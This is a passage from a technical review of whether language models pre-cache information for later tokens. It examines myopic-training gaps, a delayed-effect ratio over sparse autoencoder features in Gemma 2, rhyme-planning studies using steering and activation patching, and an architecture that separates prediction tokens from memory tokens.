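Both versions are defensible. If the keys and values belong to the position that reads them, as Wu and colleagues assume, then learning to compute them well is part of making the present prediction, and a myopic model should be able to do it. If they instead belong to the position that produces them, a strictly myopic model would not be trained to make them useful to other positions. This second kind of myopia is stricter, so it should produce a larger gap.

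The published description leaves some doubt about which version produced the 0.76. Rofin and colleagues present their method as the one Wu and colleagues proposed, and they describe it as blocking gradients between the loss at one position and the activations at another, which fits both versions. Their released code would settle the question. The toy results do not settle it, because a model with untrained keys and values could probably solve the majority task perfectly, as the myopic models did. The task needs only even attention, and random value weights still keep different tokens distinguishable.

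The two gaps can't be treated as measurements of the same quantity on different texts until someone trains the story model with both versions. That experiment would be small, with a four-layer model and 1,000 updates per run. Even if the stricter version accounted for half of the 0.76, the remainder would be three times GPT-2's gap.

### Removing one feature from a finished model

Retraining a large language model for attribution would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues looked for a measure that uses only the trained model's weights. They applied it to Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters.

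They also needed features to measure. The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to approximate hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large stock:

$$h \approx b + \sum_m f_m(h)\, w_m .$$

Each direction $w_m$ is a feature, and $f_m(h)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features at any given token. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts on which it is most active. Rofin and colleagues used a published autoencoder with 16,384 features for layer 15 of Gemma 2, along with feature descriptions that another language model had written from such texts.

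For each feature they took a varied set of these texts, found the token where the feature was most active, set its activation there to zero and let the model process the next ten tokens. At every position $j$ they compared the original predictions $p_j$ with the altered ones $p'_j$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

$$d_j = \sum_v p_j(v) \log \frac{p_j(v)}{p'_j(v)} .$$

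If the altered token is at position $i$, then $d_i$ is the effect on the immediate prediction, and the ratio of delayed to immediate effects is

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i} d_j}{d_i} .$$

They dropped features whose removal had hardly any effect within the window (an average total below 0.05), which left 14,565 features. The table lists some of these, with shortened descriptions.

| feature | $Q$ |
|---|---|
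| class and method definitions in code | 13,711 |
| code structure and control flow | 3,309 |
| software licences and permissions | 1,854 |
| legal prohibitions | 0.85 |
| events and gatherings | 0.23 |
| the article "An" | 0.011 |
| HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |

A feature that affected ten predictions equally would have a $Q$ of 9. Most features seem to be well below that, since the distribution peaks at around 0.1 to 1, where the effect on the next token about equals or exceeds all the later effects combined. The low value for "An" makes sense because the next word has to begin with a vowel sound, and once the model has read that word, it gains little from looking back at the article.

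Rofin and colleagues describe the intervention in their main text as subtracting the feature from the hidden state. In the appendix, however, they replace the whole hidden state with the autoencoder's output, which only approximates the original. If they compared that output with the unaltered model, each $Q$ would also include the effect of the approximation error, which is unrelated to the feature.

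### Code at both extremes

Most of the features with extreme values concerned programming or the formal structure of text. Rofin and colleagues therefore had a language model judge, from each feature's description, whether it related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. They then fitted one log-normal distribution to $Q$ for these formal features and another for the rest. The standard deviation of $\log Q$ was 1.63 ± 0.03 for the formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the others. A formal feature one standard deviation above its group's median has a $Q$ about 5.1 times the median, compared with 3.4 times for other features.

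They suggest that a model needs pre-caching for tasks that resemble running a formal machine, such as tracking the nested structure of a program. This fits the formal features with high $Q$, but formal features are also overrepresented among the lowest values, where the effect is almost entirely immediate. Their $Q$ values are more spread out, but not necessarily higher on average.

Predictability may account for part of the spread. Code contains many tokens that are almost certain and others that are hard to guess. Suppose removing a feature lowers the probability of the next token from 99.99% to 99.9% and that of some later token from 50% to 25%. If we count all other tokens as one alternative, the divergences are 0.00067 and 0.144, so $Q$ is about 215. With a less certain next token, the same feature might have had a $Q$ near 1. A value of 13,711 also requires an immediate effect close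 to zero, either because the feature is irrelevant to the next token or because the prediction was too certain for anything to change it.

Averaging makes this worse because the researchers compute $Q$ for each text and then take the mean, so a single text with a nearly certain next token can dominate a feature's score. Dividing the average later effect by the average immediate effect would be less sensitive to such texts.

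The researchers also tested the hypothesis about formal features on the same features that had suggested it. As a further check, they steered the model by adding ten times a feature's direction to the hidden state at every token and letting the model generate text freely. For each feature, they sampled 64 texts of 20 tokens, counted the punctuation marks and had another language model decide which texts were code. Features with high $Q$ led to more code and punctuation than average, while those with low $Q$ did not.

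This check supports the association with code without relying on the written descriptions, but it gives weaker support for the difference in spread. For features that produced more code than the median, the standard deviation of $\log Q$ was 1.479 ± 0.030, against 1.428 ± 0.020 for the rest. That difference is about an eighth of the one the researchers found using the descriptions. The difference for punctuation was larger, at 1.519 ± 0.025 against 1.351 ± 0.022. Steering tests what a feature makes the model write, so it can't establish whether later losses taught the model that feature.

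### From $Q$ back to gradients

Rofin and colleagues justify $Q$ as an estimate of the pre-cached influence divided by the direct influence. Let $h$ be the hidden state, $w$ the feature's direction, $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the weights, and $\Delta$ the amount by which the feature's value differs from its final one. Let $L_c$ be either the immediate loss or the sum of the later losses. The influence of each is then

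$$I_c = \Delta\, w^\top J J^\top \nabla_h L_c .$$

The proof treats $JJ^\top$ as a common factor of the two influences and cancels it. This leaves the ratio of $w^\top \nabla_h L_{\text{later}}$ to $w^\top \nabla_h L_{\text{now}}$, which compares how strongly a change along $w$ affects each loss. But $JJ^\top$ is a matrix between two vectors, and it cancels in general only if it maps $w$ to a multiple of itself. Otherwise a weight update that improves one direction of the hidden state also moves the feature.

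An example with two dimensions shows how much this can matter. Let

$$w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \nabla_h L_{\text{now}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \nabla_h L_{\text{later}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Cancelling the matrix gives an estimated ratio of 1. With the matrix included, the direct influence is proportional to 1 and the pre-cached influence to $1 + 0.5 \cdot 4 = 3$, so the true ratio is 3. If the last entry were $-4$ instead, the true ratio would be $-1$, meaning the later losses would push against the feature, but the estimate would still be 1.

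The next step replaces the gradients with the measured effects of removing the feature. It uses a linear approximation, although the divergence grows with the square of the change near its minimum. For small changes, the approximation is too large by a factor of two for both effects, so the error cancels in their ratio. But setting a feature to zero where it is most active is not a small change, and the immediate and later effects may level off at different points. The derivation also assumes that the model's predictions exactly match the true distribution of text, which allows divergences between predictions to be used in place of changes in loss.

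Even if all these steps were exact, $Q$ would describe only the neighbourhood of the finished model, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. It estimates which losses would restore the feature if someone removed it now, and these may differ from the losses that built it. For example, a feature might first develop because it helps the next prediction, and later layers might learn to retrieve it from earlier positions only afterwards. By the end of training it could have a high $Q$ although pre-caching played no part in its origin.

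$Q$ also leaves out the shared component, which in Othello contributed more than the pre-cached one. For example, the open-quotation feature would have a high $Q$ at "the" if later positions retrieved it from there, even if the model had learned it only from immediate predictions at full stops.

Researchers could check the estimate in the story model, where both the true influences and $Q$ are available. They could compute $Q$ for the same features at several stages of training and see whether it ranks them in the same order as the gradient accounts do.

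### Features that help to predict tokens further ahead

If pre-caching explains why the linear probes in Future Lens could decode later tokens, such probes should rely on the features that mainly affect later predictions. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2.

For each distance $t$, up to five tokens ahead, they trained a matrix $W_t$ on text from the Pile. It transforms the hidden state at layer 15 so that Gemma's own output step, which they left unchanged, predicts the distant token. They then broke each matrix into its singular components, which rank the directions of the hidden state by how strongly the matrix responds to them. Let $V_r$ contain the top $r$ of these directions and let $e$ be the vector with which the autoencoder detects a feature. The overlap between them is

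$$\cos A = \frac{\lVert V_r V_r^\top e \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert} .$$

It is 1 if the feature lies entirely within the directions that the matrix uses most, and 0 if it is perpendicular to all of them.

If pre-cached features made distant tokens predictable, this overlap should increase with $Q$, but the two were negatively correlated at all five distances. Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis". They conclude that distant tokens are predictable because predictions at different positions need similar features, not because of implicit planning.

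The result favours breadcrumbs as an explanation for why linear probes can decode later tokens. A probe can predict "York" from a hidden state that merely makes "New" likely. Features that raise the probability of "New" have a large immediate effect and so a low $Q$. If most decoding of later tokens works this way, the matrices should overlap with low-$Q$ features, as they do. The small gap in GPT-2 also fits this explanation.

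It is weaker evidence about whether Gemma 2 prepares for later predictions, because a feature can be essential to a later prediction without indicating which token will come. In Random-Random-XOR, the first bit determines the third only in combination with the second. If a model relies on a stored copy of the first bit, removing that copy reduces a certain prediction of the third bit to a 50/50 guess, a divergence of 0.69. The removal doesn't affect the prediction of the next token, so $Q$ is very high. Yet a matrix trained to predict the third bit from the hidden state at the first would learn to give the copy no weight.

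Much of what a model must remember about a program may be of this kind. An open class definition restricts what can follow, but the token five places later also depends on the tokens in between. Carries and partial products in multiplication are similar. The features with the highest $Q$ mostly concern code structure, so the test is likely to miss them.

The overlap is also an indirect measure of what a matrix uses. If a feature is rarely active in the Pile, there is little training pressure for the matrix to respond to it, even if it would be useful on the right text, whereas $Q$ is computed only from texts where the feature is most active. A feature can also overlap with an important direction only because it resembles another feature that the matrix uses.

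Rofin and colleagues title this part of their work "Pre-caching and look-ahead are separate phenomena", and the experiment supports that claim better than the broader one about planning. A more direct test would remove the high-$Q$ features from the hidden states, do the same with an equally active set of low-$Q$ features, and compare how much accuracy the matrices lose at each distance. To include features that matter only in combination with later tokens, the test could also give the predictor the tokens in between and measure how much the original hidden state still adds.

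## Rhyming couplets and planning for a later word

The features with the most delayed effects in Gemma 2 were hard to link to any particular later token. Rhyming couplets make the link easier to find, because the first line determines which sounds the second line can end on. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 use couplets to test whether language models choose a rhyme before they write the second line.

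Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and the model is about to start the second. The rhyme word, perhaps "night", is several tokens away. The second line will probably begin with a word like "And" or "She" whatever the rhyme is, so representing "night" at the line break does little to help the model predict the next token.

A model can produce a correct rhyme without planning it. It could improvise, generating most of the line without representing an ending and using "fright" to choose a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. To distinguish planning from improvisation, researchers have to examine the hidden states before the rhyme and test how changing those states affects the output.

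### "Rabbit" at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model arrived at "rabbit". This tool, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, approximates the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million features, few of which are active at any one token. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

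They then suppressed both features at the line break and added a feature for "green", which changed the final word. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. They promoted "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

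Some of the lines with injected words lead naturally to their endings, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", while others, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", do not. One of the successes shown for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

Suppressing a feature gives better evidence of what the model normally does than injecting one, because injection shows only that the model can use a feature placed at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed such features in the other poems or the model does not always plan. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

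### Steering 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler test that needs no transcoder and applied it to 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide planning into two stages. In forward planning, a model represents some property of a later goal token at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the tokens in between.

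Their method steers a model from one rhyme to another. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they compute

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{ight}} - \bar h_{\text{ing}}\big),$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average hidden state, at one layer and one position, over 85 first lines with that rhyme. They add $s$ to the hidden state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Under steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

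Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which also rhymed worst without steering. (A base model has had only pretraining.)

Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning, but a model that improvised, looking back for a rhyme only at the last moment, would respond in the same way. Changing the sound of "wing" in the hidden state at that word has much the same effect as ending the first line with a different word, so the improvising model would find the new sound when it looked back. The line break is a better place to test for planning, because it has no sound and can contain the rhyme only if the model has moved the information there. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3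 27B.

To test backward planning, the researchers take a finished couplet, delete the first line and the last word of the second, and ask the model to supply the missing word. After "And stood for years, enduring every", an answer such as "trick" counts as correct if the deleted first line ended in "brick". All 23 models produced the right rhyme sound more often than chance. The researchers estimated chance from how often each sound came up after lines written for other rhymes.

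The topic of the first line could account for some of this. A line about a bird's wing makes singing a natural subject, so the next line might lead towards "sing" even if the rhyme had no effect until the last word. The steered couplets are a better test because the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes. Their second lines led to the new sound about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one, so steering changed more than the last word.

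Much of the preparation seems to happen late in the second line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line but contribute mainly near its end. In four examples, transferring only these heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's choice between two continuations.

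These open models also seem to plan less specifically than Haiku. Maar and colleagues steered two of them at the line break towards either "light" or "night", which rhyme. The probability of the intended word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The smaller model, at least, seems to represent mainly the rhyme sound at that point. The text it has already read determines that sound, but would not determine a specific choice of word like "rabbit".

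### Information at the line break that most models do not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared what probes can find at the line break with what the model uses. The study covered Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model, Ma and Rui took 1,200 couplets, had the model rewrite the second line, and fitted linear probes to predict the rhyme word the model produced.

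Probes at the line break worked better in larger models. In Gemma-3, they were more accurate than probes one token later, by 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and by 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, this advantage was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models.

As a control, Ma and Rui fitted probes to ordinary text from the Pile. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a unigram baseline, which uses only how common each token is. The rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break, and the couplet probes predicted it far more accurately.

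The control shows that this kind of probe cannot predict just any token eight places ahead, but the last word of a couplet is easier to predict than a token in ordinary text. Once the first line has set the sound, few words can end the second, whereas almost any token may appear eight places later in ordinary text. A probe might also learn from the training couplets that a line ending in "fright" is often followed by one ending in "night", and then predict the rhyme from a hidden state that contains only the sound of "fright".

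Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching to test whether the model uses the information. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and another in "fear". They replaced a hidden state from the first run with the corresponding one from the second and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". They took 20 samples for each of five pairs.

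In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word in the earlier layers changed the rhyme, but this effect dropped around layer 30. The effect of patching the line break rose to a peak rate of 0.63 at layer 33, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78. At that layer, the rate ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 across the five pairs. No other model showed a clear effect at the line break.

The table shows the rates when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at all layers at once.

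| model | patch at the last word | patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe can predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, yet replacing those activations rarely changes how the second line ends. These models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line. They might still use the line break as a backup, since the first line's last word is left in place and the model could follow it when it conflicts with the replaced activations.

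Even Gemma-3-27B does not depend on the line break alone. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only one of the two tokens, the model could still rhyme. It did badly only when they blocked attention to both.

Ma and Rui traced the transfer of the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They replaced the hidden state at the last word and recorded what these heads produced at the line break. In a second run, they left that hidden state unchanged and inserted only the recorded outputs. The rhyme changed in 57% of samples, about 90% of the peak rate from replacing the whole hidden state at the line break. The 90% is uncertain because it is a ratio of two estimates from five pairs of prompts, and its confidence interval extends past 100%. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

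Ma and Rui call the use of the line break an emergent phenomenon tied to "specific model scale and architecture". Size alone cannot explain it, because steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, which they did not test, but not in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Their results match those of Maar and colleagues on where Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B can be steered.

### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

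Ma and Rui's patching experiment tests only forward planning, because their prompts already included the first few words of the second line and they scored only the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that suits the word.

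They found the clearest planning over a distance of two tokens. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and switching off its features for the planned noun made it less accurate in those cases. Maar and colleagues also found that steering towards a different noun changed the article in all 23 of their models.

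This fits both teams' definitions of planning, but it isn't evidence of pre-caching, because a model can learn it from the loss on "an" alone. A rhyme represented at the line break is better evidence about the effect of later losses, because it helps so little in predicting the next token.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. In Qwen3 14B, features that signal the approaching end of a line typically made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Most of the second line was already written by then, as one would expect from improvisation.

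They also steered the models by weakening the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymes about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain.

To check whether those words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, then let the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words in the steered line suited that rhyme no better than the original words did.

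This seems to contradict the backward planning that Maar and colleagues report for every model, including Qwen3. The studies intervened and measured in different ways:

| test | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| change the hidden state at the last word and check the rhyme | rhyme changes | rhyme changes |
| change the hidden state at the line break and check the rhyme | little or no effect | rhyme changes |
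| finish a steered line without seeing the first line | leads to the new rhyme about as well as an ordinary line leads to its own | the same |
| finish a steered line with the first line present and steering still on | leads to the new rhyme no better than the original line does | not tested |

In the third test, the words of the second line are the only clue to the rhyme, so even a slight tendency to prepare for it can show up. In the last test, steering already pushes the model towards the new rhyme, so a small contribution from the line is harder to detect. A large contribution should still have been visible, since the steered models produced the new rhyme less than half the time. Hanna and Ameisen also had to identify rhyme features with a rule that misses many of them, so their steering may have been less complete than adding an average difference.

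Short phrases may explain why both results hold. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active in Qwen3 14B shortly before the model wrote "in the night". A phrase like that would make the rhyme easier to guess without the first line, even if the rest of the line did not prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen then used such features to steer the model in ordinary prose. At most 10% of the outputs were coherent texts that contained the intended word and had adapted their wording to it.

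They saw a similar difference between information being present and being used when they asked models to add a new animal to a story. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could often predict the animal. Yet when they replaced all the hidden states at that token with those from another prompt, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

### How the rhyme could have reached the line break

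All four studies examine finished models. None of them tracks the gradients that produced a rhyme feature during training, or removes those gradients to see whether the feature still develops.

Storing a rhyme at the line break and using it several tokens later is consistent with pre-caching. In Gemma-3-27B, the five heads and the patching results show a path through which the gradient of the loss on the rhyme word could have shaped the computation at the line break.

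However, Qwen3 and Llama-3 models rhyme by reading the first line's last word directly, so the loss on the rhyme can become small without any computation at the line break. The path-finding models had a similar alternative, and the later losses did not train them to prepare. The line break could still be a convenient place for a model to combine the sound with the meaning of the first line and choose a word such as "rabbit" once for the whole second line.

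The rhyme may also help the model predict the first word of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" after a line about moonlight, the second line began with "Upon" instead of "Illuminating". If the choice of ending affects the first word even slightly, the loss on that word also contributes to the gradient at the line break.

Circuit sharing could also explain why information about the rhyme appears at the line break. Just before the end of the second line, the sound of "fright" directly helps the model predict the next token, and the weights that learn to retrieve it there also run at the line break. But a circuit that retrieved the sound at every position would probably do so after the second line as well, and Maar and colleagues found a feature for "-ight" in Gemma 2 9B that is active at the line break after the first line but not at the one after the second. The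 shared circuit would therefore have to detect whether a rhyme is still due, which it could have learned to do while predicting the second line. Ma and Rui measured the attention of the five heads in Gemma-3-27B only from the line break, so one could still check whether these heads also attend to the last word of the first line just before the rhyme.

Post-training is another possible cause. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers and often with reinforcement learning on its own output. Training on examples uses the same next-token loss and cross-position gradients as pretraining, so any planning it adds could still be pre-caching. Reinforcement learning also rewards openings that make the rest of the line easier, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan.

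Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on both rhyming and their measures of planning. This may be only because the tuned models follow a request for a couplet more reliably, since all the rhyme measures rise with the ability to rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen compared base and tuned Qwen3 models, but not on couplets. The base models were somewhat better at choosing "an", and the tuned ones were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in small arithmetic problems.

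Steering at the line break also works in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so pretraining was enough for both models to learn to use a rhyme stored there. Lindsey and colleagues studied only the finished version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its more specific plans, such as "rabbit", could have come from pretraining or post-training.

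## Separate computation for prediction and for memory

When a model stores a rhyme at the line break, the same hidden state also holds the information needed to predict the next word. Janus expected this sharing to make next-token predictions somewhat less accurate. Monea and colleagues similarly hypothesize that predicting the next token and supplying keys and values to later positions compete when both use the same hidden state, and that a model with separate hidden states for the two jobs will predict better.

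If breadcrumbs were the whole story, the same features would serve both jobs and separating them would bring little.

### A second token for every prediction

After each input token $x_i$, Monea and colleagues insert a prediction token $\rho_i$, so the model processes $x_1, \rho_1, x_2, \rho_2$ and so on. Every prediction token starts from the same learned vector and gets all its information about the text through attention. The model predicts $x_{i+1}$ at $\rho_i$, and the loss is computed only at the prediction tokens. Both kinds of token go through the same layers with the same weights.

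The keys and values of input tokens stay available for the rest of the text, while those of prediction tokens expire after $w$ steps. The table shows which tokens the token in each row can attend to, for a text of three tokens and $w = 1$.

| | $x_1$ | $\rho_1$ | $x_2$ | $\rho_2$ | $x_3$ | $\rho_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ● | | | | | |
| $\rho_1$ | ● | ● | | | | |
| $x_2$ | ● | ● | ● | | | |
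| $\rho_2$ | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| $x_3$ | ● | | ● | ● | ● | |
| $\rho_3$ | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● |

By the third step $\rho_1$ has expired, but $x_1$ remains.

To see what this does to the gradient, suppose first that no other token could ever attend to a prediction token. With a separate copy of the weights for every token, as in the triangle of gradients, the total would be

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big[ \nabla_{\theta_{\rho_i}} \ell_i + \nabla_{\theta_{x_i}} \ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_{x_i}} \ell_j \Big].$$

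Gradients from later losses reach only the input tokens, so the prediction token $\rho_i$ is trained only by the present loss. The input token is still trained by both present and later losses, because $\rho_i$ attends to it and the gradient of the present loss flows back through that attention.

Monea and colleagues used $w = 64$ in their main experiments, so the separation is incomplete. Gradients from losses up to 64 steps later reach $\rho_i$ directly, and gradients from more distant losses can reach it indirectly, because $x_{i+1}$ can attend to $\rho_i$ and pass on information from it through its own permanent keys and values.

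The design separates hidden states but not parameters, so the gradients for prediction and memory still add up in one update to the shared weights. The same weights can perform different computations for the two tokens because the tokens start from different vectors and attend to different things.

### Lower loss at about twice the training compute

Monea and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on the same 20 billion tokens, in the same order, from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The table gives the standard transformer's validation loss and how much lower the loss was for each of three modified models.

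| parameters | standard loss | doubled memory | delayed state | separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53M | 3.107 | −0.034 | −0.021 | −0.042 |
| 131M | 2.858 | −0.030 | −0.029 | −0.048 |
| 379M | 2.648 | −0.038 | −0.037 | −0.058 |
| 831M | 2.537 | −0.042 | −0.045 | −0.067 |
| 1.678B | 2.458 | −0.047 | −0.048 | −0.068 |

The separated model is best at every size, and its lead over the standard transformer grows from 0.042 to 0.068. Its average accuracy on five standard benchmarks is 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points higher. At the largest size, before the final lowering of the learning rate, the separated model needed 18 billion tokens to reach the loss that the standard one reached after 47 billion.

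Processing two tokens for each token of text makes training take 1.72 times as many arithmetic operations as the standard model at 53 million parameters and 1.97 times as many at 1.678 billion. Text generation is only 5% to 10% slower and needs 1% more memory, because the model processes $x_i$ and $\rho_i$ together in one step and permanently stores only the keys and values of $x_i$.

For a fixed amount of training compute, the choice is less clear, because the saved operations could go into a larger standard model or more text. At the smallest budget that Monea and colleagues compared, the best standard model's loss was 0.045 lower than the best separated model's. The losses were equal at about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and at the largest budget the separated model's loss was 0.020 lower.

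### Two controls for the extra token

The prediction token gives the model an extra pass through all its layers before each prediction. This could lower the loss even if prediction and memory never competed, so the other two columns of the table matter more for the hypothesis than the comparison with the standard transformer.

The model with doubled memory is the separated model without the expiry, so later positions can attend to every earlier prediction token. It uses more compute than the separated model and 75% to 81% more memory than the standard one, but achieves only about 60% to 80% of the separated model's gain. Monea and colleagues argue that permanent storage forces the prediction tokens to serve both prediction and memory again. That claim is too strong, since attention could learn to ignore the old prediction tokens and rely on the input tokens. Evidently, either the model does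 not learn to do this in training or the additional entries interfere. In either case, a larger memory does not explain why the separated model does better.

The delayed-state model is a closer match. It also inserts a prediction token and uses the same amount of training compute. However, it stores the prediction token's keys and values permanently and discards the input token's after 64 steps, so the same hidden state is used both for prediction and as long-term memory. This model reproduces 50% of the gain at the smallest model size and 71% at the largest.

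The rest of the improvement, the separated model's advantage over the delayed-state model, is almost constant, between 0.019 and 0.021 at all five sizes. The growth from 0.042 to 0.068 therefore comes from the extra computation, which both models have. Monea and colleagues describe separation as "the key component" of the improvement, but in their own control it accounts for less than a third of the improvement at 1.678 billion parameters. The results also don't suggest that competition between the two jobs gets worse with scale. That need not contradict the growing gap Wu and colleagues found in Pythia, because a larger model could prepare more for later tokens and also have more room to do so.

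Chance could affect a difference as small as 0.02, and each model in the table was trained only once. Monea and colleagues therefore repeated the training at 131 million parameters with three random seeds, on 10 billion tokens. The separated model beat the standard model by 0.050, the delayed-state model by 0.015 and the doubled-memory model by 0.016, all with p-values below 0.005. The delayed-state and doubled-memory models were equivalent to within 0.01. The advantage is therefore real at this size, and because it stays constant across the other sizes, chance is unlikely to explain it there either.

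The delayed-state model has another disadvantage, unrelated to competing jobs. All prediction tokens start from the same vector, so their first-layer values are identical, and the first layer gets no information about which words stood more than 64 steps back. The separated model's first layer does get this information, because that model keeps the input tokens. This may explain part of the 0.02 difference between the models. If it explained all of it, the difference would probably have shrunk as the models grew from 8 layers to 48, but it did not.

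A fourth variant suggests that the choice of which keys and values to store matters even when prediction and memory are on different tokens. Like the delayed-state model, it permanently stores the prediction tokens' keys and values, but it predicts at the input tokens, so the two jobs are still separate. Its performance collapses with small windows, while the original separated design works with windows of any size.

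### Where the later losses end up

To check that the architecture routes gradients as intended, Monea and colleagues measured how strongly a loss $k$ steps ahead affects the weights as used at a token $p$, compared with the present loss:

$$r(p, k) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_p} \ell_{i+k} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_p} \ell_i \rVert} .$$

The ratio is an average over 8,000 source positions, for distances of up to 512 steps. At every distance, the separated model's input tokens had a higher ratio than the tokens of a standard transformer, and its prediction tokens had a lower one. The delayed-state model's prediction tokens also had a low ratio, although they hold the permanent memory. Once its input tokens had expired, their ratio fell below that of the separated model's input tokens.

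The pattern fits the design, but the ratio can rise even if the gradient from later losses does not. Suppose the present loss contributes a gradient of length 1 at an ordinary hidden state and a later loss contributes one of length 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1. If moving the prediction to another token halves the first gradient, the ratio doubles to 0.2, although the gradient from the later loss is unchanged. The ratio also omits the angle between the two gradients, which would show whether they oppose each other.

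A second test measured how much the finished models rely on their long-term memory. Monea and colleagues hid all permanently stored keys and values more than 64 steps old and recorded the rise in loss. The rise was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large in the separated model as in the delayed-state model. They conclude that the gradients from later losses produce a memory that the model depends on. The separated model does use its older entries more, but those entries also contain the words themselves, starting in the first layer. Hiding the words may account for much of the increase in loss, whether or not the model also computed features for later use.

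Myopic training could test more directly whether the result depends on later losses. Without cross-position gradients, training optimizes each hidden state only for the prediction at its own position. If the advantage of 0.02 over the delayed-state model comes from competition between prediction and memory, it should disappear when both models train myopically. If it comes from the words being available in the first layer, it should remain.

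### Keeping information and preparing it

If separating prediction from memory helps more than the extra computation explains, then the two jobs probably interfere under ordinary training, and serving later positions reduces accuracy on the next token somewhat. But the interference might not involve any preparation. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", the upper layers have to turn the hidden state into a high score for "Paris". A position a hundred tokens later might only need a record that the word here was "in" and that the sentence was about the tower. Making the prediction would then overwrite information about the past, so the model would do better with separate hidden states even if it never computed any features for later tokens.

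Experiments with separated models have so far compared losses, gradients and dependence on memory. They have not identified the features in the input tokens' hidden states or tested whether any of them represent later tokens. This would be easier to do here than in a standard transformer. Researchers could fit the same linear probe at $x_i$ and $\rho_i$, then alter a feature at $x_i$ in the keys and values that later steps read, leaving $\rho_i$ unchanged. If later predictions changed, this would show that the model uses the feature for them, separately from any role it has in the present prediction. The feature might still have been learned from the present loss, which also sends gradients to $x_i$.

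### Rival designs with the same routing

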